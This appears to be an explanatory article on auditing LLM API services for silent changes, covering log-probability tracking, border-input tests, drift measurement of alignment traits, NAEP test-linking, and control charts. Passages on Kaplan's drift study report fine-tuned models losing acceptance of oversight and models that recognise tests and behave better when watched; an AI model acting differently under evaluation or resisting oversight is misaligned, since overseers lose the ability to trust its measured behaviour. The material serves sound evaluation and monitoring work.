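Each of these audits cost less than a dollar, but Chauvin and colleagues estimate that sending the prompts every hour would cost $146 a year.

### Why identical requests give different probabilities

Some services return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so 61% becomes about −0.5. A tester can learn much more from these numbers than from the chosen token, but the numbers also vary between identical requests.

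For each possible token i, the model computes a score, z. It turns the scores into probabilities with

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. Log probabilities use T = 1, and the model computes them before it makes the random choice, so the choice can't explain why they vary.

The scores themselves shift slightly because computers round numbers, which makes the order of additions matter. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the example that a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. Identical requests get different results mainly because the load, and therefore the batch size,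 varies, according to an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab quoted in Willison (2025). Successive requests may also go to different chips.

A tester therefore can't just check whether today's log probabilities equal yesterday's.

### Tracking log probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. They repeat the request several times in each period and average the log probability of each token. Their statistic is

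S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where n is the number of different tokens that appear, āᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the first period, and b̄ᵢ is its average in the second.

Here is an invented example with three tokens and four requests in each period.

| Request | "Hello" | "Hi" | "The" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1 | −0.50 | −1.20 | −2.50 |
| Before 2 | −0.52 | −1.17 | −2.46 |
| Before 3 | −0.49 | −1.22 | −2.53 |
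| Before 4 | −0.49 | −1.21 | −2.51 |
| Average before | −0.50 | −1.20 | −2.50 |
| After 1 | −0.55 | −1.12 | −2.43 |
| After 2 | −0.57 | −1.10 | −2.38 |
| After 3 | −0.56 | −1.09 | −2.42 |
| After 4 | −0.56 | −1.13 | −2.41 |
| Average after | −0.56 | −1.11 | −2.41 |

The averages differ by 0.06, 0.09 and 0.09, so S is 0.24 ÷ 3 = 0.08.

A permutation test shows whether 0.08 is more than noise. If nothing changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, and any other division of the eight requests into two groups of four should give a similar S. Exchanging "Before 4" with "After 1", for instance, gives only 0.042. Only two of the 70 possible divisions reach 0.08, the real one and that one with the labels swapped. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or 0.029, which is below 0.05. Larger samples have too many divisions to try all of them, so a computer tries a random selection.

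Services return log probabilities for only the most likely tokens, so a token can be missing from some replies. When one is missing, Chauvin and colleagues assign it the lowest log probability in that reply, since its true value can't be higher.

In the example, the probability of "Hello" fell from about 61% to 57%. Someone who saw only the chosen tokens would need about 1,500 replies from each period for a difference of that size to exceed the margin of error.

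### How small a change the tests can detect

To compare the methods, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, removing some of its weights (pruning) or adding random noise to its weights. The changes range from tiny to drastic. They applied the benchmark to five open models with up to 8 billion weights.

The measure of accuracy was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a method gives a higher statistic when it compares the original with an altered version than when it compares the original with itself. Guessing would score 0.5.

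| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The margins of error for log-probability tracking and the benchmark overlap considerably, so log-probability tracking may not be more accurate overall, though it clearly costs less. The yearly costs assume one reply to each prompt per hour, but the accuracy figures come from tests with ten replies per prompt from each version. At one reply per hour, a tester would need ten hours after a change to collect a full new sample.

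Log-probability tracking also detects much smaller changes. If an AUC of 0.9 counts as reliable, Model Equality Testing reliably detected missing weights only when at least half were missing, and the benchmark only when at least a sixteenth were. Log-probability tracking reliably detected the change when 1 in 1,024 weights was missing, the smallest share tested. It also detected a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation.

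All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. In one of the models, a LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

### Four months of hourly tests

Chauvin and colleagues then tracked 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers, sending hourly requests for more than four months in 2025. They tracked the endpoints for a combined 42.8 years, or about 375,000 hours, so an hourly test at an ordinary significance threshold of 1% would have raised about 3,700 false alarms, too many for the test to be useful.

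Instead, they compared each endpoint's latest 24 replies with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. This rule removes most of the method's sensitivity. When S is 1.0, log probabilities have moved by 1.0 on average, which multiplies or divides a typical token's probability by about 2.7. The rule would have missed the change in the invented example, and probably a single step of fine-tuning. It could also miss a gradual change, as could any comparison of neighbouring periods.

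Even so, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers. Two of the changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so there may have been only 35 separate events. No provider confirmed any of them. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

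Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is partly because most of the tracked endpoints served such models, but open-weight models also seem to have changed more often. The closed models seem to have been those from OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, which together had three suspected changes in 11.3 years of combined tracking, or about one every four years. The other providers had 34 in 31.5 years, or about one a year.

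A company that hosts someone else's open-weight model doesn't usually retrain it, so many of the detected changes were probably in the software, the chips or the precision of the weights. The changes are therefore weak evidence that any lineage was still changing.

OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no suspected changes. They included gpt-4o-2024-08-06, a snapshot that Liu later suspected had been silently updated between May and June 2026. Hourly tracking in those two months might have shown whether it had changed.

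### Services that return only text

Most services don't return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues got them from only 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Providers can also make the method more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when used through OpenRouter.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe a cheap method for services that return only text. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the likeliest reply. For two tokens whose scores differ by g, the probability of the first is

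p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g / T)).

Suppose two tokens are tied and an update raises the first one's score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises from 50% to only 51%. At 0.01, it rises to 99%, so a few replies are enough to reveal the change. If the first token had already been ahead by 1 at that lower temperature, it would have been practically certain both before and after the update, and the replies would not reveal the change. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, almost any small change becomes easier to detect with a border input and harder to detect with any other prompt.

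Exact ties should almost never happen, but rounding and varying server load make near-ties behave like exact ties. This noise complicates log-probability tracking but is useful here. To find border inputs, the researchers send very short prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keep those that get differing replies. They found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints.

The simplest version of the test raises an alarm when a token appears in one period but not the other. This would cause many false alarms with a single prompt. If two tokens are equally likely, three new replies will all be the same 25% of the time even if the model hasn't changed. The chance of this happening on all five of five independent prompts is 0.1%, so the researchers use five and average the results.

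On a version of TinyChange with nine models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while the best earlier text-only method reached 0.61 at that price. The $2.20 pays for 15 requests an hour, enough for a complete test every hour. Log-probability tracking costs 14 cents a year at one request an hour but would cost about $1.40 at ten, which narrows the price gap between the two methods.

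The researchers also monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog explains one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many weights.

The method fails when a service hides the model's reasoning, because the tester never sees the first token the model generates. Any test that reads only one token can also miss changes that appear later. For example, a new conversation consisting of "x" would not have triggered Claude Code's idle-session bug.

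### Telling a new model from ordinary variation

A stricter threshold or more data makes statistical false alarms rarer, but services that constantly vary for ordinary reasons are harder to deal with. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built a monitor that sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the replies with an earlier set. In November 2025, they used it on the open model Kimi K2 as served by several providers. One provider, DeepInfra, set off an alarm almost every time, while the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, never did. The DeepInfra alarms may all have reflected real changes, but a tester could hardly have told which of them, if any, came from a new version of the model.

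One solution is to run a null test first and look only for differences larger than the variation it shows. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ask a model about facts at the edge of its knowledge, where it makes some mistakes consistently, and compare the answers with those from a trusted source of the same model. Their test detected all 155 substitutions of a different model and raised no alarm in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, but so few comparisons can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17%. An audit costs about $0.67 even for GPT-6 Astra. *API-TAIL* (2026) goes further by including the many legitimate ways of serving one model in the null hypothesis. It met its standard for false alarms on all 26 ordinary, honest endpoints, and it could detect a provider that sent 10% of requests to another model.

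If a model's weights are public, a tester can run an authentic copy and compare the service against it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach. According to *DiFR* (2025), the method ranks each reply from the service against about 100 replies from the local copy. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. Outsiders can't run this test on closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude.

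### Changes that may not matter

Even a correct alarm can have a harmless cause. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor detected a change at the provider Parasail. Parasail confirmed that it had switched to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The replies had changed, but not because anyone had retrained the model.

The size of the statistic is only a rough guide to whether a change matters. When Gao and colleagues compared versions of Llama on programming problems, the distance between two versions' answers explained about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Some versions worded their answers very differently but were almost equally bad at the task. Measuring how much a change matters requires a different kind of test.

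These statistics also don't show the direction of a change. In the "Hello" example, S would still be 0.08 if the two periods were swapped, so an improvement and its exact reversal give the same result. Alarms alone also can't show whether a lineage has levelled off. An endpoint that set off an alarm every month for ten years might have been improving throughout, or its provider might just have kept moving it between data centres. Chauvin and colleagues recommend using their method to decide when to run larger tests, which is probably its best use.

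## Measuring the size and direction of change over years

Change detectors compare a service with its own recent past and show only whether it has changed. To measure how far a lineage's behaviour has moved in five years, and in which direction, testers need a scale that means the same thing every year. They also need to know the smallest shift the scale can detect, and to notice if the test itself changes. AI researchers have only recently begun to work on these problems, which American education officials have dealt with since the 1970s. In 1986, a redesigned test gave those officials results they found implausible.

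### Thirty questions in six wordings

In October 2026, Kaplan published a test for measuring shifts in a model's tendencies. It uses questions about what the model would do in some situation, such as whether it would let its operator shut it down. Another model rewrote each question in six ways. Thirty questions measure self-interest, meaning whether the model turns down resources, access or influence that its task doesn't need. Thirty more measure acceptance of human oversight. For harmful requests, Kaplan used one wording each of 35 questions from HarmBench, a public benchmark.

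A separate model, the classifier, sorts the replies into categories, one of which counts as "aligned", meaning what a safe model should say. The score is the percentage of aligned replies, so comparing scores over time shows whether that percentage rose or fell, and by how much.

For the null test, every version answered all the questions twice. The two sets of replies typically differed by about three points on self-interest. The 95% confidence interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, which is the rate expected by chance.

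He traced only 2% to 16% of the variability in comparisons between versions to the classifier, which gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored 600 replies a second time. Most of the rest came from the models' own randomness, so asking more questions would improve precision much more than using a better classifier.

A consistent classifier can still be wrong, so Kaplan checked it by labelling 20 replies himself and having an AI assistant label 60. The classifier matched these labels for 96% of the replies that took a clear position, but did worse with replies based on a misunderstanding of the question.

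### Known doses of harmful training

Kaplan checked his measurement by fine-tuning copies of Qwen3.5-9B on known shares of harmful medical advice. He trained each copy on 6,000 questions and answers and compared it with one trained only on correct answers. When the copies reasoned before answering, the shift did not show until the harmful share reached 90%. The table gives the size of the change in the self-interest score, in percentage points.

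| Harmful share of the training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, fell by 19 points at 75% and by 31 at 100%.

The measured change also depends on which model is used as the baseline. With reasoning off, the Qwen copy trained on correct advice refused harmful requests at a rate 31 points lower than the original model. Kaplan had not planned that comparison, but if the result holds up, even harmless training can weaken refusals. Someone who compared the copies trained on harmful answers only with the original model would have attributed all of the change to those answers.

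Kaplan also measured the models' internal activity, using a method published by other researchers. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, the internal signal associated with power-seeking had already made 71% of its full shift, although the answers with reasoning on showed no effect. Training on correct advice had moved the same signal about twice as far as this mix did, without worsening the model's self-interest score. Internal measurements therefore need a harmless comparison, and outsiders can't measure a closed model's internal activity.

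A little reasoning hid most of the change. At 75% harmful, the fall was 21 points with no reasoning but only 5 after 256 tokens of reasoning. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed the answers the model gives directly. Reasoning may also let the original safety training take effect. Whatever the cause, a provider that shortens a model's reasoning to save money could suddenly expose a shift that had built up over years.

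Most doses had only one training run. With reasoning on, Kaplan discarded replies that hit the length limit and asked again, which probably hid part of the drift. Nobody knows whether as much drift is hidden in models larger than these two, which have 8 and 9 billion weights.

### How small a shift a test can detect

By convention, a shift is detectable if a test would find it 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no shift. Such a shift is at least 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the measured difference. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a shift half as large requires four times as many questions.

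Asking both versions the same questions also reduces it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two versions' scores, and r is the correlation between their scores on individual questions. If both versions find the same questions hard, r is positive and part of the error cancels. The table applies this to two versions that each get about 80% of 500 questions right.

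| Questions | Standard error of the difference (points) | Smallest detectable shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Different for each version | 2.5 | 7.1 |
| The same for both, r = 0.5 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| The same for both, but in related groups that triple the variance | 3.1 | 8.7 |

Variance is the square of the standard error. Each group in the last row could be several wordings of one question, or several questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all the questions about it wrong, so its answers are not independent evidence. A tester who ignored the grouping would expect to detect shifts as small as 5 points, when the smallest detectable shift was actually 8.7 points.

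In Kaplan's data, the six wordings raised the variance by up to three times. Miller found a larger effect in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions in 588 groups. The correct standard error was three times the naive one, so the variance was about nine times as large, and the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions.

Asking each question several times also reduces noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise in a model's answers, which repetition reduces, from the noise in the choice of questions, which it doesn't. In an example of Miller's with 198 questions, asking each one ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable shift from 13.2 points to 7.5. Using the same number of requests to ask 1,980 different questions would lower it to about 4.2. Repetition is therefore most useful when good questions are scarce, as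 they are in a test that has to stay secret for years. Miller advises against setting the model's randomness to zero to avoid repeated requests, because doing so changes the behaviour under test and can make scores vary more from question to question.

Kaplan's 30 self-interest questions could detect a shift as small as about 3 points with reasoning on and about 8 with it off. Smaller shifts were detectable with reasoning on because Qwen gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, so its replies varied little. At those rates, detecting a one-point shift would take about 300 questions with reasoning on and 1,900 with it off. Changes in rare behaviour are even harder to detect. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version.

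### Putting a limit on "no change"

When a test finds no significant shift, an equivalence bound is a limit on how large the shift could still be. Kaplan uses the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% confidence interval. For the model trained on 75% harmful answers, with reasoning on, the interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9 points, giving a bound of 2.9. For the 25% model with reasoning off, it ran from −9.2 to +0.3, giving a bound of 9.2. Neither result differs significantly from zero, but only the first is much evidence of stability.

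Even the bound of 2.9 is too tight, because it doesn't include variation between servers. Kaplan measured the 75% model and its comparison on different rented servers, and the unmodified Qwen's score varied by up to about 3 points from server to server.

Tight bounds on the size of a change are possible in some cases. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, compared a model stored at 4-bit precision with its 16-bit original. He found no difference in the quality of its English or Chinese prose, down to a resolution of 0.3 points on his scale. A provider could use such a result to show that a cost saving had done little harm.

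To show that a lineage has levelled off, a tester has to bound the change over the whole period by comparing the newest version directly with the first. It also helps to decide in advance how much change is small enough to ignore. Kaplan used 5 points as a reference when planning his drift experiments but did not formally fix his bounds before measuring.

### The reading scores of 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government programme, has tracked schoolchildren's reading since 1971. Rothman (1988) reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* that scores on the 1986 test had fallen steeply among 9- and 17-year-olds in only two years. NAEP's executive director called the figures "unbelievable". Scores for 13-year-olds and in other subjects looked normal, and other organisations' reading tests showed no similar decline.

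Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control as causes of the 1986 drop in reading scores. They could not rule out the changes NAEP had made to the test, or estimate their effect from the existing data. A government panel then blamed those changes, according to *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988). Pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 one and had answered more questions about their backgrounds. The panel added that the 1984 scores might have been unusually high. One member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, thought instead that the decline was real and that schools had caused it, partly by teaching less phonics. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula don't change that fast.

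Reanalysing the old results could not settle this, so in 1988 NAEP gave both the 1984 test and the 1986 test to samples of that year's pupils. Any difference between the two sets of results had to come from the tests. *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) summarises the resulting report, *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990). According to the report, reading had declined only slightly by 1986 and had recovered by 1988, and most of the apparent fall probably came from putting the old questions in a different context. The report advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure," and acknowledged that no one fully understood the results.

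The questions themselves had stayed the same, so keeping a list of questions isn't enough. An AI tester takes the same risk by reordering the questions, adding an instruction or moving them into a longer conversation.

Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes how NAEP split into two tests after 1986. The main test changes with the curriculum, while a separate long-term trend test kept the same questions, booklets and procedures. When the trend test needed updating, NAEP randomly assigned pupils to the old or the new version. The *2004 Bridge Study* by NCES, the government agency that runs NAEP, attributes the differences between the two versions entirely to pupils with disabilities and English learners, more of whom could take the new version.

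That series is still running. K-12 Dive reports that 13-year-olds read no better in 2025 than in 1971, and that their scores have been falling since 2012. Scores must have risen at some point before 2012, so comparing only the first and last results would wrongly suggest that they had stayed flat.

### Linking two editions of a test

A test can't keep all of its questions for decades. NAEP published some after each round and never used those again. It published about half of the questions from its first mathematics test, in 1972–73, and reused the rest in 1977–78 (Haertel, 2016, *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*). Repeated questions like these, called anchor items, make it possible to put two editions of a test on one scale.

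NAEP's statisticians linked those two mathematics tests using log-odds. If a share p of the answers to a question is correct, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, 0.41 at 60% and 2.94 at 95%. In the formula behind Epoch AI's index, the log-odds depend on capability minus difficulty, so comparing two models' log-odds on the same question cancels out the question's difficulty.

Suppose version 1 of a model averages 60% on the first edition of a test and version 2 averages 52% on the second. The two editions share five anchor questions, and each version answers them many times.

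| Anchor | Version 1 (% correct) | Version 2 (% correct) | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 0.41 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 0.41 |
| C | 60 | 69 | 0.39 |
| D | 70 | 78 | 0.42 |
| E | 50 | 95 | 2.94 |

Anchors A to D rose by similar amounts, 0.41 on average. Version 1's average of 60% on the first edition has log-odds of 0.41. Adding the anchors' average rise gives about 0.81, which converts back to about 69%. This is version 2's estimated score on the first edition, nine points above version 1's. Its raw score fell by eight points only because the second edition is harder. The estimate is approximate because it treats all questions in an edition as equally hard.

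Anchor E rose far more than the others. If the tester included it in the average, the estimate for version 2 would be 79% instead of 69%, and the apparent gain would double. This is item drift, in which a question becomes easier or harder for some reason other than a change in the ability it is supposed to measure. Kolen's example is a question about acid rain that NAEP used in its science tests between 1978 and 1988. Pupils got better at it, presumably because acid rain was in the news. With an AI model, the answer may have got into the training data.

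A tester can find a leaked anchor question by looking for one whose results change differently from the rest, but only if most of the anchors have not leaked. If four of the five had leaked, the one that hadn't would stand out instead.

### Leaked questions, new judges and models that recognise tests

Every test of a commercial model sends the questions to its provider, so a leak becomes more likely over the years. Testers can address this by adding new, unpublished questions to each edition. They then have to find out how hard the new questions are, which they can do by giving them to a frozen reference model. This model serves the same purpose as the ancestral bacteria that biologists revive from the freezer. Unlike the pupils NAEP tested in 1971, it can take every future edition.

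For example, suppose a frozen reference model gets 60% on the anchors and 50% on the new questions, a difference of 0.41 in log-odds. The newest commercial version gets 80% on the anchors. If nothing has leaked, it should get about 73% on the new questions. If it gets 60%, the tester should suspect that it has already seen the anchors. A reference much weaker than the models under test would get nearly every hard question wrong, which would reveal little about how hard each question is. The tester therefore needs to freeze a newer reference every few years and run it alongside the old one for a while.

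New questions also help when models reach the top of the scale. Kaplan had a second judge grade replies from 1 to 7, and 97% of the self-interest replies from the model trained on correct advice got a 7, so that scale could show a decline but hardly any improvement.

Kaplan argues that a judge doesn't have to be more capable than the model it judges. If the judge makes the same mistakes with the old and new versions, the mistakes cancel when the scores are compared. This fails if the judge can't detect the change. It could also fail if the judge prefers long answers and the new version writes longer ones, because the bias would then raise only the new version's score. When a judge has to be replaced, the new one can grade the stored replies of earlier versions, much as NAEP gave both tests to pupils in 1988.

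A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Two judge models rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like test questions. Answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests drifted no more or less than answers to the others, and the models mentioned testing most often in a condition that produced no drift. This is mildly reassuring, but Kaplan had no questions from real users to compare with his own. He also cites an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

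Models' ability to recognise tests could create a false trend over several years. Kaplan cites research in which larger models were better at recognising tests. If each new version recognised more of the questions and behaved well when it did, safety scores would rise even if behaviour with users stayed the same. A frozen reference wouldn't reveal this, because its ability to recognise tests doesn't change.

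### A design for a long series

A long series of tests on a commercial lineage could combine these methods. Each part catches a different error.

| Part | Error it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen open model on the tester's own computers | Changes in the judge, prompts or scoring software | Changes in the provider's service |
| Retained anchor questions | Editions that differ in difficulty | Leaks that affect most anchors |
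| New, unpublished questions | Leaked anchors and scores stuck at the top | New questions that measure a slightly different trait |
| Two or more runs of each version | Noise that looks like change | Faults that affect every run |
| Reasoning both on and off, where possible | Shifts that reasoning hides | Tendencies that no question covers |
| Stored replies | Differences between an old judge and its replacement | Blind spots that both judges share |
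| Questions taken from real use | Good behaviour that appears only in obvious tests | A model that still recognises the test |

This is a modest amount of work on Kaplan's scale. Thirty questions in six wordings, each asked twice, give 360 replies. Testing the newest version, the oldest one still available and the frozen reference, each with reasoning on and off, takes 2,160 replies per trait.

The tester would subtract any change in the reference from the change in the lineage. If the newest version scores six points lower than the first, and the reference has fallen by three points over the same period, about three points of the decline remain. If each change has a margin of error of three points, the difference between them has a margin of 4.2 points, so the remaining decline could be chance. Running the reference more often than the other models would narrow this margin. The subtraction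 also assumes that the fault affected both models equally, which is less likely if one is near the top of the scale.

When the provider's own serving systems may have caused a measured change, an old dated snapshot on the same service can act as a second reference, although outsiders can't be sure that the snapshot has stayed the same.

A long series also creates many chances for false alarms. Someone who tests 20 traits every month at the 5% level should expect about 12 false alarms a year even if nothing changes. The software described in *evalci* (2026) can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. The correction makes real shifts harder to detect, so it helps to choose two or three main traits before the series begins and treat the rest as exploratory.

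## Monitoring methods from industry, medicine and public health

Someone who tests a service every day needs a rule for deciding when a bad result is worth investigating. Factories, hospitals and health agencies have developed such rules over the past century. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, suggests that AI researchers may be overlooking useful monitoring research from other fields. Each method needs some changes first, because it assumes something that isn't true of AI services.

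### Control charts

Walter Shewhart, who worked on quality control for the Bell telephone company, drew the first control chart in 1924. It plots one result per day and raises an alarm when a result falls outside the limits

μ ± 3σ

where μ is the baseline average and σ is the standard deviation of the daily results when nothing has changed.

Suppose a coding assistant attempts 100 tasks a day and normally completes 70% of them. The standard deviation of its daily pass rate is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so limits set three standard deviations from the mean are 56.3% and 83.7%. If an update lowers the true pass rate by one standard deviation, to 65.4%, most daily results will still fall well inside the limits. Because each day is compared with the limits separately, the chart won't flag ten poor days in a row if each one is within them.

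The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the shortfalls instead:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + (μ − x_t)/σ − k)

Here x_t is the result on day t, and the sum starts at zero. The allowance k, usually 0.5, keeps ordinary noise from building up. The chart raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold, h, and a matching sum detects rises. If the assistant scores 66%, 64%, 67% and 63% on four days, C rises to 0.37, 1.18, 1.34 and then 2.36, although none of the scores is near the Shewhart limit.

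The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives recent days more weight than older ones:

z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)z_{t−1}

The exponentially weighted moving average starts at μ and triggers an alarm when it moves outside the limits μ ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ)). With λ = 0.1, today's result has a weight of 10%, yesterday's 9%, the previous day's 8.1%, and so on. With L = 2.814, the limits in this example are 67.0% and 73.0%.

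Statisticians compare charts by their average run length, the average number of samples before an alarm. The software company SAS says in its documentation that this should be long when the process is on target and short after a shift. On a Shewhart chart, an unchanged process has a 0.27% chance of crossing a limit each day, which means one false alarm every 370 days on average, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*. After the fall to 65.4%, the lower limit is only two standard deviations below the new average, so the daily chance of an alarm rises to 2.3% and the average wait drops to 44 days. The CUSUM and EWMA figures below come from the tables in Douglas Montgomery's textbook *Introduction to Statistical Quality Control*.

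| Chart | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a 4.6-point fall | Days to detect a 13.7-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart | 370 | 44 | 2.0 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 4 | 168 | 8.4 | 2.2 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | 465 | 10.4 | 2.6 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.1, L = 2.814 | 500 | 10.3 | 2.9 |

With h = 5, the CUSUM detects the smaller fall about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and raises fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart detects a collapse slightly faster, so it makes sense to run both.

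Individual results vary widely around these averages. Half the time, the Shewhart chart would take more than 30 days to detect the smaller fall. In SigmaXL's simulation of a CUSUM, half of the unchanged processes had a false alarm within 255 samples. The tables also assume a sudden, lasting change. *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024) describes a free software package that testers can use to calculate run lengths for a steady decline.

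### Short baselines and repeated tasks

A control chart assumes that μ and σ are known. A factory can run a stable process for months to measure them, but OpenAI updated GPT-4o about every ten weeks in its first year. In the coding example, a baseline from 14 days of tests has a typical error of 1.2 points. If the baseline is too high by about that much, the CUSUM with h = 5 raises a false alarm every 139 days on average instead of every 465.

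The formula for σ is also wrong if the tester uses the same tasks every day. Suppose the assistant always solves 60 of the 100 tasks, never solves 20, and solves each of the other 20 half the time. Its average is still 70%, but the standard deviation is only 2.2 points. A chart built for 4.6 would detect changes much more slowly than necessary. Faults that last for days have the opposite effect, because they make neighbouring results vary together, so noise can look like a trend. The tester should therefore estimate σ from null tests spread over many days.

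Someone monitoring 75 Shewhart charts should expect a false alarm about every five days. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a paper from a 2026 workshop on monitoring machine learning, warns that even small error rates can add up to so many alerts that people stop paying attention.

After a true alarm, the tester sets a new baseline and restarts the chart, so the chart doesn't record how much a lineage has changed since its first version.

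### Daily trackers of coding agents

Several independent websites now test coding assistants every day. MarginLab runs Claude Code on 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of software engineering problems. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that a change must reach about 13.8 points to be statistically significant with 50 tasks, 4.8 with 350, and 2.3 with 1,400. The threshold should shrink in proportion to the square root of the number of tasks, which would give 5.2 and 2.6 points for the larger samples, so those two reported thresholds seem slightly too low.

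The larger problem is the 5% significance level. Applied to a new result every day, it produces a false alarm every 20 days on average, compared with every 370 days for a Shewhart chart. MarginLab's weekly and monthly figures are therefore more useful than its daily ones.

In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown follows Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on the same benchmark. He sensibly gives each model version its own baseline, the median of its first 14 days. Claude Code's baseline rose from about 54% with Opus 4.6 to 65% with Opus 4.7. He then reports a "real, recent drift" because the latest day's score was about 52%, a difference significant at the 5% level. Over 95 days, about five days per product should reach that level by chance.

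If Brown's tracker ran 50 tasks a day, as MarginLab does, a score of 52% would be 1.9 standard deviations below the baseline and would add only 1.4 to a CUSUM with a threshold of 5. Seven such days in a row would bring the CUSUM to 10, which would be strong evidence of a decline. Brown advises readers not to trust a single bad day. He sells a service for switching between models, so he has a commercial interest in people believing that models drift.

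His figures for Codex were about 58%, 54% and 56% for three successive versions. With 50 tasks a day, the difference between two 14-day medians has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so one of the updates could have brought a gain of several points despite the apparent plateau.

The site with the most fully described statistics is AI Stupid Level, which tests models on coding, reasoning and tool use. AI Stupid Level's *How we test AI models and detect drift* gives the formula for its detector, a Page-Hinkley test:

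m_t = m_{t−1} + (average so far − x_t − δ)

The detector raises an alarm when m rises more than a threshold above its lowest value. This is a CUSUM test for falls, with a running average as the baseline. On a 100-point scale, δ is 1 point and the threshold is 30 points for coding and reasoning, so a lasting 5-point fall adds about 4 points a day to m at first. The site also simulated how well the detector works at different levels of daily noise.

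| Standard deviation of daily scores | 3-point falls found within 30 days | Median delay for a 5-point fall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 91% | 8 days | None in 44,000 days |
| 3 points | 88% | 7 days | One in about 4,400 days |
| 5 points | 84% | 5 days | One in about 180 days |

The false-alarm rate depends heavily on how noisy the scores are, because the threshold is a fixed number of points. Tool-use scores vary by 2.1 to 7.2 points a day, depending on the model. The site applies a stricter rule to these scores, but that rule detects fewer than half of lasting 3-point drops within a month.

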